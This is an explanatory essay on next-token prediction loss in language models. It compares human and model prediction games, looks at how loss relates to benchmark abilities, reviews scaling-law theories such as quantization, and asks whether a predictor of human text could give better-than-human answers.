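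A model that learns only this lookup predicts the last three of the four points perfectly but has a loss of 2.3 bits on the first. When it has to write a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and is right one time in five. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans" cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

Learning to predict the later points could have taught the model to trace an arm, but the cheat makes tracing unnecessary. Only the first point requires planning, and the model would have to learn the entire backward search from that one token. As with the 24 rounds of a hash function, learning part of the method may not reduce the loss at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the same problem affects other tasks that require looking ahead, including writing stories.

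*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) replied that models can learn the task with ordinary next-token training if researchers change the setup, so the failure isn't inevitable. The loss function doesn't favour the cheat over planning, since a model that planned would have a loss of zero, but gradient descent may never find that better solution. Planning may be easier to learn from natural text than from the puzzle, because people sometimes write outlines or explain where an argument is going. Nobody knows how much of the planning behind ordinary text is as well hidden as it is in the puzzle.

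### Could breadth alone remove most of the remaining loss?

A predictor could learn far more facts than any person knows while reasoning no better than an ordinary person. This is plausible because there are always more rare facts to learn, while tokens that require a long inference contribute little to the average loss. An ordinary model can also do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single pass, but a larger model can store more facts.

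Knowledge and reasoning seem to improve in different ways. Li compared 100 models released at different times and found no clear improvement in how many obscure facts a model of a given size stored. By contrast, earlier research on the Densing Law found that the model size needed for a given score on standard tests halves about every three and a half months. Li concludes that developers keep finding ways to fit reasoning into fewer weights but can't do the same for facts that have to be stored one by one. The contrast may be less sharp, though, because some of those tests, such as MMLU, also measure knowledge.

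*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) compared answering factual questions with writing code. The two skills scaled differently with model size and data, even after adjusting for how much of each kind of text the models had seen. The best model size for a given amount of computation could change by nearly 50% depending on the mix of skills in the test text. A single average loss therefore combines at least two kinds of progress.

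But storing facts takes a lot of capacity, which is also a reason to expect training to favour reasoning. Learning the word "tölva" helps only with Icelandic text about computers, while learning to follow a swap helps with every cup game. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store only about 0.002 bits per token of training text, so it can't reach a low loss without learning patterns that apply widely. In their experiments, models memorized individual texts until they ran out of capacity, then memorized less as they learned more general patterns.

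General skills also compete for that capacity. Gu and colleagues replaced some of the maths text in a training set with exercises on calculating the slope of a line. The models didn't learn the skill at all when the exercises fell below a certain share of the data or the model was below a certain size. A model might fail to learn a form of reasoning that appears in only a few specialist papers for the same reason it fails to learn an obscure birthday.

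None of these studies measures how much of a real model's excess loss comes from missing knowledge and how much from missing inference. So it's reasonable to guess that training produces, for a while, a predictor with superhuman breadth of knowledge and ordinary depth of reasoning, but such a predictor can't be perfect. Even a model that had stored every fact in print would have a loss of 2.3 bits on the result of a new cup game if it couldn't follow the swaps.

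## Human readers and language models compared at prediction

Small language models predict ordinary text better than people do, even though most adults can write more coherent prose than these models and can follow the coin in a cup game. Shlegeris and colleagues, several of them at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested this with two online games. They first reported the results in a 2022 forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, and revised them for a 2024 journal article.

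### Guessing the next token

In the first game, a player worked through a random passage of web text, guessing the most likely next token at each step before the website showed the real one. Sixty people played for $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses.

On average, the players were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million weights, beat every player. In the 2022 post, GPT-3 had scored 49%, and one player, who made only 70 guesses, had beaten a different model of the same size as GPT-Neo-125M.

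The models might have seen some of these web pages in training, but memorization probably doesn't explain the gap. When Shlegeris and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-125M on a larger collection of text, it was right 48.1% of the time on passages from its training data and 48.3% of the time on passages it had not been trained on.

The players' unfamiliarity with tokens may explain more of the gap. Someone who correctly expects the word "unhappiness" still has to guess where the model's vocabulary splits it. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it's unclear how much of the narrowing came from players no longer having to guess the splits.

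In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whole words rather than tokens. They divided the transcript of a half-hour podcast among six groups of 50 people, who saw up to ten words at a time and typed the next one. The average person was right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the".

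Shlegeris and colleagues cite this 28% as the score of an ensemble of 50 people, against 36% for GPT-2, but it is the average score of an individual. The group's most common guess did much better. According to Goldstein and colleagues, people and GPT-2 both got the same 27.6% of the words right, people alone got another 9.2%, and GPT-2 alone got another 8.4%. That implies about 36.8% for the group's top guess and 36.0% for GPT-2, so GPT-2 was better than a typical person but no better than 50 people voting.

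A vote among 50 people can identify the most likely word, but it doesn't give a usable log loss, because any word that nobody guessed would get a probability of zero.

### Estimating a person's perplexity

Training rewards good probabilities rather than good top guesses, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game to estimate people's perplexity. Because people can't state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the game asked them to compare two. The 54 players saw an opening of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token. One was the real token, and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. Players rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one by choosing one of 11 buttons, from 1% to 99%.

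These comparisons can be turned into a probability for the real token. Suppose the only possible words after "I take my coffee with" are "milk", "sugar" and "honey", and the real word is "milk". A player gives "milk" an 80% chance against "sugar" and an 80% chance against "honey", so the player considers each alternative a quarter as likely as "milk". Relative to "milk", the three words have weights of 1, ¼ and ¼, which add up to 1.5. The player's probability for "milk" is therefore 1/1.5, or two-thirds. In general, if h is the player's probability and y is the real token,

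h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

where the sum covers every token x in the vocabulary, including y.

The full sum would take about 50,000 comparisons for every prediction. The researchers instead sampled a few alternatives from GPT-2 small and divided each one's ratio by the probability GPT-2 gave it. For example, if GPT-2 gave "sugar" a probability of one quarter, the ratio for "sugar" would count four times whenever that word was drawn. This method, called importance sampling, gives the same total as the full sum on average.

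With alternatives chosen this way, a player who thought GPT-2's tokens looked exactly like real ones would have had reason to answer 50% every time, even when one word seemed far more natural. The researchers therefore weighted each score by GPT-2's probability for the correct token, so that the best strategy was to report how likely each word seemed relative to the other. Some players found this scoring hard to understand.

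In the 2022 post, people did worse than every model tested, including a two-layer model with 14 million weights. The journal article claims only that people are worse than GPT-2 small at giving calibrated odds for pairs of tokens.

This estimate is much less reliable than the scores from the guessing game. It used only 120 predictions and assumed that all players had the same probabilities in mind. The buttons also capped the odds at 99 to 1, even if a player thought one word was a million times more likely than another. When the researchers rounded the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose a lot but people's hardly changed, so precise odds matter to the score. Some of the people's high perplexity probably reflects poor calibration rather than poor knowledge of language.

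One source of error favoured people, because a small sample tends to miss rare alternatives that would add a lot to the sum, which makes the estimated loss too low. In a test on models whose true loss was known, this error was at most about 0.5 bits with 40 samples per opening. The researchers judged the gap between people and models to be much larger.

Roger later said the original results were slightly overstated, partly because players had struggled with tokens. But Roger was still confident that even the smallest base models people use in practice to generate text, such as one with 1.6 billion weights, easily beat people at prediction.

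### Why earlier figures put people ahead

Before these games, a widely cited comparison put people ahead of language models. In a 2020 presentation, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 per word and GPT-3's at 20.5. Gwern's essay of the same year used a human figure of about 0.7 bits per character. The two human figures roughly agree, because a perplexity of 12 is 3.6 bits per word, or about 0.65 bits per character if a word and its space take 5.5 characters.

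The figure of 12 came from a 2017 study by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues in which people rated sentences, rather than predicting words, on a scale from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). The researchers fitted a curve relating several models' perplexities to the ratings of their sentences, then extended it far beyond the best model to find the perplexity that would match human writing. So 12 is an estimate of how well a model would have to predict to write like a person. It describes human prediction only if people predict as well as a model that writes like them. The scores for people and GPT-3 also came from different collections of text.

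The figure of 0.7 is near the bottom of Shannon's range for the entropy of English, and a person's loss can be much higher than the entropy. This table converts the main figures to the same units, assuming 4.5 characters per token:

| Figure | What it describes | Bits per character | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's 12 per word | Prediction a model would need to write like a person | 0.65 | 8 |
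| Gwern's human level | Assumed human loss | 0.7 | 9 |
| Shannon's range | Limits on the entropy of English | 0.6 to 1.3 | 7 to 60 |
| Cover and King's best bettor | One person's measured loss | 1.29 | 56 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Model's measured loss on varied text | 1.08 | 29 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | Model's measured loss on varied text | 0.81 | 12 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Cover and King's subjects bet on the next character of a biography written in 27 symbols, while the models predicted a mixture of texts with punctuation and capitals. But people seem to beat GPT-J only in the two rows where nobody measured a person's loss.

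The guessing game alone can't rule out a low human loss. Someone who always narrowed the next token down to three or four equally likely candidates could be right 29% of the time with a loss of 1.8 bits per token, or 0.4 bits per character. People's uncertainty is surely more spread out than that, but we can't tell from their top guesses how much more.

OpenAI also published a human perplexity of about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, compared with 3 for GPT-3, but gave no source for the human figure. LAMBADA is a set of passages in which the task is to predict one word from a broad context. Even if the human figure is right, it doesn't apply to typical web text, where many tokens are much harder to guess.

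### Whether practice would close the gap

Commenters on the 2022 post argued at length about whether the contest was fair. People who call a program superhuman at the board game Go are comparing it with champions who trained for years, but the token game's players had a few hours of practice at most. Seven of them made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%, no better than the rest. This shows that people don't improve quickly, but it is weak evidence of what years of practice would do.

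One commenter reported scoring 747 points in the second game, against 755 for GPT-2 small, and thought that better calibration was the main thing left to learn. Another scored 175 in a game where the two-layer model scored 921. A third suggested having people practise for several days and measuring the gain from each doubling of practice time. Shlegeris guessed that the best people would still lose to GPT-3 but was unsure about GPT-2.

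Another critic argued that practice was irrelevant because the brain already predicts language well, and the games can't measure that ability. A player has to turn a feeling about a sentence into a deliberate choice of token or percentage. The critic said a language model would also do badly if it had to click the same buttons with a robot arm. The critic concluded that people's brains must predict text at least as well as GPT-3 did, since people read, write and do maths better than it did.

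That last step is doubtful. Others have replied that people may be good at maths for reasons that have little to do with predicting web pages. A brain may also be excellent at working out what a speaker means without predicting whether the speaker will say "big" or "large", a choice that rarely matters in life but always affects log loss.

People predict upcoming words even when nobody asks them to. Goldstein and colleagues played the podcast to nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The recordings of their brain activity contained information about each word up to 800 milliseconds before it was spoken. This supports the critic's view that prediction is a normal part of listening, but it doesn't show that the brain's probabilities are better than a model's.

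### Evidence from reading

People read a word faster when they expect it, so researchers can study people's predictions without asking them to press buttons or guess tokens. Researchers can compare the time readers spend on each word with a model's log loss for that word. If people had a hidden ability to predict like a large model, we might expect large models' log losses to explain reading times best.

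In early studies, models that predicted words more accurately also explained reading times better. From about 2022, however, studies of more powerful models found the reverse. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small explained reading times better than both simple word-counting models and the much larger GPT-J and GPT-3.

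Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that newer models have too much knowledge and memory to predict words as human readers do. For example, if a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9 in the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo," its loss is only 0.15 bits, which predicts almost no reading delay at that word. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born might give it a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 6.6 bits, and slow down.

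A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Models also have near-perfect access to the text in their context, so when a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

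Making models weaker can make them more like human readers. Oh and Linzen cite work in which models fitted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, far fewer than developers now use. Limiting a model's access to earlier words also improved the fit in several studies. Some training on biology and physics textbooks made models fit specialists' reading better, but too much made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from natural texts, where nobody controlled what readers knew or had to remember.

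Reading times also reflect more than prediction. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", a reader first assumes that the hiker discovered a dog, then has to reinterpret the sentence at "was". The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes an eye-tracking study of such sentences. Models predicted how long people would pause on an unexpected word if they kept reading forward. But people spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after the confusing part, and no model predicted an increase of more than 29 milliseconds.

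Oh and Linzen suggest that this mismatch might arise because a model can track several interpretations at once. It might also arise because repairing a misunderstanding is a separate process from predicting the next word. So the poor fit of large models doesn't prove that people predict badly. But many of the mismatches involve names and repeated passages, where the obvious explanation is that models have better memory. This makes it less likely that readers have a hidden ability to predict as well as large models.

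### Predicting well and writing well

Shlegeris and colleagues found that their results surprised some people, because people wrote much more coherently than GPT-2. Writing coherently requires only one good continuation, so it doesn't show that someone can allow for all the good continuations, as prediction requires.

Suppose writers finish a story with one of ten sentences, each equally often, so the entropy, which is the lowest possible average loss, is 3.32 bits. A person gives a probability of 55% to the sentence they would choose themselves and 5% to each of the other nine. A small model gives each of the ten 9% and the remaining 10% to nonsense. The person's average loss is 3.98 bits and the model's is 3.47, so the model is the better predictor. But the person always writes a sensible ending, while the model writes nonsense one time in ten if it samples from its probabilities. At that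 rate for every sentence, only about 12% of its 20-sentence pages would be free of nonsense.

One commenter on the 2022 post proposed calling a model human-level only when judges can't tell its long texts from people's. GPT-2 would have fallen far below people on that test. The researchers replied that they wanted to compare people with models on the task models are trained to do. Both standards are reasonable, but a model can meet one long before it meets the other.

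The small models in these experiments wrote poor prose and couldn't reason reliably, yet they outscored the people who played, so superhuman performance at this task doesn't require even ordinary human intelligence. A person's poor score is likewise weak evidence of low intelligence, because much of the task is guessing other people's word choices and recalling facts that few people need.

The human score varies with the text, how much practice people have had, how they give their answers, and whether one person answers or fifty vote, so it isn't a fixed point on the loss scale either. Because the score is an average, a model can match it without having a person's abilities.

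## What lower loss buys in capability

Loss is an average, so it isn't obvious what a model gains when its loss falls further. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that the last small reductions matter most because they require the most intelligence.

### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Gwern's essay describes what a model learns as its loss falls. He took the essay's figures from watching small networks that predict one character at a time, and he says the figures are only illustrative.

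| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every possible byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter and the space are |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plus punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words appear near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
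| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genres, so samples sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for people |

The early reductions in loss are large and easy. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss by about 3 bits per character, but the model still writes gibberish. Later skills lower it far less. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that predicts a pronoun but gives "he" and "she" equal probability adds 1 bit of loss. The sentence is 73 characters long, so this is only about 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. By Gwern's estimate, a story in which someone is alive and then dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

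Gwern argues that as a model masters the easy patterns, more of its remaining errors are ones that only reasoning can fix, such as working out that ice cream in a freezer won't melt or keeping track of what a dozen schemers at a dinner want. He compares this to people's lives, where nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it. People differ mainly in rare decisions, where one mistake among millions can put someone in jail. Gwern quotes Collobert and colleagues' doubts about the last 0.2 bits per character and concludes that those bits are the most valuable.

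He calls the argument logically impeccable but says it never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. He thought there might not be enough text in the world for rare cases of reasoning to stand out from the noise. The models might also be much too small or have the wrong design, or they might go on absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from a few examples persuaded him that scaling was working anyway.

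A model that already writes well can lower its loss further by learning obscure facts, without reasoning any better. Gwern gives good reasons to think that some of the final reductions in loss require better reasoning, but not that most do.

### Checking the units

Gwern puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at about 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 roughly halved the loss. But these numbers are probably in different units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, so it is in bits per token. The 1.73 comes from a scaling law,

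loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, which was 3,640 units for GPT-3. Gwern doesn't give a unit for the result, and in one note he calls it a perplexity. It is most likely in nats, because machine-learning software often uses natural logarithms, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mention in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. Since 1.73 nats is 2.50 bits, the loss fell from 3.32 to 2.50 bits per token, which is a quarter rather than a half.

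These figures are per token, whereas Gwern's stages are per character. At 4.5 characters per token, GPT-3's 2.50 bits per token is about 0.55 bits per character, which is below the 0.7 that Gwern took as the human level. He had asked how anyone could deny that a model below 0.7, able to predict text as well as a person, truly understood everything. GPT-3 may have been below 0.7 when he wrote this, and it clearly didn't understand everything. The comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to treat any single loss value as the point where a model begins to understand.

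Whatever unit the loss is measured in, the scaling law predicts that a thousand times as much computation would lower it by 28%. Gwern wrote that he didn't know what new abilities a reduction of about that size would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did.

### Big gains in ability from tiny changes in loss

Suppose one token in 10,000 takes hard reasoning to predict, and a model that learns this reasoning lowers its loss on each of those tokens by 5 bits. Its average loss falls by 0.0005 bits per token, the same reduction it would get from the commas in the earlier example. Under the scaling law above, GPT-3 could have matched that reduction by training with 0.4% more computation.

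A large fall in loss can also bring very little ability. Suppose web pages are 500 tokens long, and one page in 50 ends with the same 100-token copyright notice. A model that memorizes the notice might save 2 bits on each token of the notice, or 200 bits each time it appears. That is an average of 4 bits per page, or 0.008 bits per token. Memorizing this one notice would therefore reduce the loss 16 times as much as learning the hard reasoning would.

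So it's possible in principle for loss and ability to have almost nothing to do with each other. In practice, they are closely related.

### How well loss predicts test scores

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions, and tested many of the models at several points during training. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

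Scores on trivia and common-sense questions rose steadily as the loss fell. On four harder sets, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), the models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2 nats per token, and then they began to improve. Until then, accuracy on MMLU, where each question has four options, stayed around 25%.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Du and colleagues use loss instead of size, so an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't. Under either definition, researchers can't predict the ability by extending the trend in weaker models' scores.

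Critics such as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that sudden improvements come from the way researchers score the tests. For example, suppose a maths problem takes five steps, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises gradually from 50% to 90%. Its loss on each step falls gradually from 1 bit to 0.15, but its chance of getting all five steps right rises from 3% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap if we count only correct final answers. Du and colleagues checked this explanation on the two exam sets using measures that change gradually, such as the probability a model gave the correct option. They still found a threshold, although one of the measures also changed somewhat before that point.

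The 2.2 nats figure applies only to their mixture of text and their way of splitting it into tokens. To compare models from different developers, Huang and colleagues measured bits per character instead. They tested 31 base models on recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. The text was web pages for knowledge, Python code for programming and research papers for maths. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, close to a straight line. When they combined all three areas, the correlation was −0.93, and a typical model's score was about 3 percentage points from the fitted line.

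The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, as when the researchers compared maths scores with the loss on general web pages. This fits the arithmetic above, because tokens that take mathematical reasoning are a larger share of a maths paper than of the web, so predicting them better lowers the average loss more on the maths paper.

Huang and colleagues studied only well-trained models, because weaker ones gave noisy results. They also left out of the maths comparison three Qwen models that scored better than their loss predicted and had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. The main limit on this evidence is that the models differed in many ways at once. A larger model with more training tends to be better at both predicting text and answering questions, so loss and benchmark scores can correlate strongly even if some ways of lowering loss, such as memorizing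 a copyright notice, don't improve the answers.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The text a model trains on affects how much ability comes with a given loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared over 6,000 versions of models saved during training, measuring each one's loss on general web text and on the correct answers to test questions. For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed a smooth curve, so models that predicted web text equally well also predicted the answers about equally well. Changing the training data moved this curve substantially, while changing the model's size or even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, had little effect.

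Two models can predict the same web text equally well but differ in how well they predict correct answers, because they were trained on different data. Huang and colleagues' models also had different training data, yet their scores stayed close to a line. Matching the test text to each subject may have removed much of the difference.

A lower loss on the answers doesn't guarantee more correct answers, either. One Mamba model's loss on difficult science questions fell along the expected curve, but its accuracy never rose above chance. It gave the right answers more probability without ranking them above the wrong ones often enough.

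When a model's predictions are nearly perfect, its loss can stop indicating how capable it is. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss. Their models filled in a hidden word using the words on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. After a model had practically reached the minimum loss, more training still made it better at other tasks, such as identifying the hidden grammatical category behind part of a sentence. Larger models also did better at these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The researchers could also train a model to be worse at the other tasks while keeping its loss the same.

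They also considered a perfect predictor that looks up the correct probabilities in an enormous table. For other tasks, a simple linear formula worked better when they fitted it to the internal activity of an ordinary trained network than to the table's probabilities. The table's predictions were perfect, but useful information was easier to extract from the network's internal activity. A perfect predictor's usefulness for other tasks can therefore depend on how it arrives at its predictions.

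This is consistent with the finding of Du and colleagues that size made no difference at a given loss. Their models were still improving, whereas Liu and colleagues studied models whose loss was already near the minimum. No model is known to have come close to the minimum on real human text, so for now a lower loss still indicates a better model.

A language model's average loss leaves out information that would help to forecast its abilities. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast language models' scores on 66 tasks. They gave it the scores from the first 20% of a training run and the probabilities that the language model assigned to 256,000 individual words of text. Its forecasts for the rest of the run were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, was off by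 3.56 points, even when given the true future values of the loss.

The neural network had its own advantage because it was given the early scores. A fairer comparison is with two other versions of the network that were also given them. One received the average probability of the words instead of the individual probabilities, and the other received no information about predictions. On eight of the ten test sets listed in the paper, the version with no prediction information did better than the one with the average. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the errors were 0.9 points with no prediction information, 1.8 with the average and 0.5 with the individual probabilities. So the individual probabilities contained useful evidence about future ability, and averaging them removed it.

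### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

Loss falls smoothly even if models learn some abilities suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A unit might be a fact, or a procedure such as adding two numbers. They also suppose that models learn the most frequently useful units first, and that how often a unit is useful follows a power law, with the k-th unit helping on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

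If α is 1, the first unit helps on 61% of tokens, the second on 15% and the third on 7%. The table shows what happens as a model learns more units.

| Units learned | Share of tokens that need a unit the model lacks | How often the last unit learned helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 1 token in 160 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1 token in 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 1 token in 1.6 million |

If every missing unit adds the same number of bits to the loss on a token that needs it, the excess loss falls to a tenth each time the number of learned units grows tenfold. More generally, a model that has learned n units has an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). The curve looks smooth because each new unit changes the average only slightly, but on a task that needs the thousandth unit, the model goes from failing to succeeding when it learns that unit.

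The formula also predicts how the loss depends on model size and data. If every unit takes up the same number of weights, a model with ten times as many weights can learn ten times as many units. Data has to grow faster than the number of units. If a model must see each unit in use a fixed number of times to learn it, learning ten times as many units takes 100 times as much text when α is 1, because the rarest unit it must learn is 100 times rarer.

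Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, a small network had to compute whether the number of 1s among three particular digits was odd or even. Its loss on any one task stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss across tasks fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Larger models predicted more of the tokens almost perfectly, but those tokens contributed little to the average loss, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on many units at once, but acknowledge that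 learning might instead be gradual. They call the assumption that everything comes in separate units probably their riskiest.

Later work partly supports the idea. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed together during training and found frequent breakthroughs, in both arithmetic and English, that didn't show in the smooth average loss. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models can gradually develop useful internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly master a whole task. A flat loss therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped learning.

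According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls as training continues. The paper's alternative "Domino" model predicts the same exponent for model size and training time. This seems to fit published results better, though the Domino model doesn't fully describe scaling either.

Whether the units are independent matters for superhuman ability. Suppose a model has to see 1,000 uses of a unit to learn it (an invented number). With Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens, it could learn a unit that helps once in 15 billion tokens, but not a method that helps once in a trillion, however valuable that method was. This example illustrates Gwern's worry about running out of text.

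A rare ability may consist mostly of common ones. A model that has learned algebra and the rules of chemistry from millions of pages might need very few examples to learn to combine them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes research in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If new science mostly takes new combinations of familiar skills, the rarity of breakthroughs in text isn't a serious obstacle to a model learning to produce it. If it takes skills that are hardly ever needed to predict text, a model could come very close to the minimum loss without learning them.

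### An explanation that doesn't need separate skills

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* explains the smooth fall in loss in a different way, based on how far back a model can usefully look. Two tokens are less strongly correlated the further apart they are, and the correlation at distance n is roughly proportional to n^(−β). A model has to detect this correlation against chance fluctuations, which in a training set of P tokens are proportional to 1/√P. It can therefore use context out to a distance of about

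n* = P^(1/(2β))

The entropy of the next token also falls as the context gets longer, and the part that more context could still remove is proportional to n^(−γ). Replacing n with n* gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For a collection of AI-written children's stories, γ was 0.325. If β were 1 (an invented value), a model trained on 100 times as much text could use context ten times as long, and its excess loss would fall by about half. The researchers measured both exponents from text, and the formula closely matched the losses of transformers trained on the stories and on Wikipedia. They tested it only where the amount of training data limited performance, and the formula assumes that models quickly learn to use the context within their range well.

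This account fits Gwern's observation that a model's later errors tend to involve words that are far apart, such as a character's death and a mention of the same character ten sentences later. But looking further back also helps a model repeat an unusual surname, which takes no reasoning. The formula predicts the loss but not which abilities come with it. A smooth scaling law is also weak evidence for separate skills, since a theory that doesn't involve them can predict the same kind of curve.

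### Giving useful tokens more weight

If the tokens that take reasoning are rare, developers can give them more weight in training. With a weight of 100 on the hard tokens in the earlier example, learning the reasoning would reduce the training loss by about 0.05 bits per token instead of 0.0005. Developers can get a similar effect by including more maths papers and fewer shopping pages in the training data, which is one reason the choice of data matters so much. They can also choose the mixture of data according to which skills depend on which others, as in Skill-It, a 2023 method that *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* mentions.

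Weighting the loss by context, such as counting maths papers more heavily, doesn't change a perfect predictor, because the true probabilities still give the lowest loss. But a model with limited capacity would use more of it on maths. Weighting by the next token itself does change the best prediction. In the coffee example, the true probabilities were 75% for "milk" and 25% for "sugar". If each "sugar" counted three times as much as each "milk", the model would minimize its weighted loss by giving 50% to each, which no longer matches how often people write each word.

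Useful tokens are also hard to identify. Choosing those with the highest loss would select coin tosses and hashes. In 2024, Zhenghao Lin and colleagues proposed training a reference model on carefully chosen text, then training the main model only on tokens where its loss was well above the reference model's. Both models do badly on coin tosses, so this method skips them. The researchers reported better scores on maths problems than with ordinary training on the same text.

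But this method can select only tokens that the reference model already predicts fairly well. If predicting a token takes reasoning that no existing model can do, both models will predict it badly, and the method will skip it just as it skips the coin toss.

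## Whether a predictor of human text can give better-than-human answers

A model can learn a great deal by predicting text and still not use that knowledge to answer a question well. Suppose someone gives a nearly perfect base model the words "The cause of Alzheimer's disease is" to continue. Most people who write that phrase follow it with something like "not fully understood", so that is the best prediction, even if the model could work out the cause from the medical papers in its training data.

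### Predicting an answer and finding one

The same problem affects every question that people haven't solved. Ordinary training rewards a model for matching what people write. The web has long contained superhuman chess games played by computers, but until recently it had hardly any superhuman answers to open scientific questions. More weights and data bring the model's probabilities closer to the true ones, so its answers become more like human answers, including their mistakes.

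At first, a model's answers improve as its predictions do, because a model that knows no facts predicts and answers badly. Once the model knows about as much as the people who wrote the text, better prediction may not give better answers. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A model that knows only correct subtraction will predict that the pupil writes 52 − 38 = 14, while a better predictor will give the pupil's answer, 26.

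A cleverer prompt may not help. Someone could begin with "Medical textbook, 2060 edition" and then ask what causes Alzheimer's. No textbook from 2060 exists yet, so any page in the training data with that heading is fiction, a joke or somebody else's experiment with prompts. A good predictor would therefore continue with the kind of cause a novelist might invent.

After instruction tuning, the model predicts what the writer of the sample responses would say. That writer is more careful than the average author of a web page, but a careful writer who doesn't know what causes Alzheimer's will say so, and the model will predict that answer.

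The objection is weaker when an experiment, rather than an author's opinion, determined what the text says. Nobody knew the results in the BrainBench abstracts before the experiments, and models picked out the real results more often than neuroscientists did. Every published discovery was new when its author first wrote it down, so a model that could anticipate it would have a lower loss on that page. Training can therefore reward answers that go beyond what people knew at the time, but only for questions that someone later answered in writing. For questions that are still open, training doesn't favor the right answer over "nobody knows".

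So a predictor might be able to find an answer but be unlikely to give it, and the user would need some way to elicit it.

### The imagined wise person

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that we could get better-than-human answers by asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people. He thought this approach should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

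The training data contain nothing by this imagined person, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model's guess is right. Two models could predict all human text equally well and still make different guesses about what the person would say, depending on which patterns among real people each model had extended.

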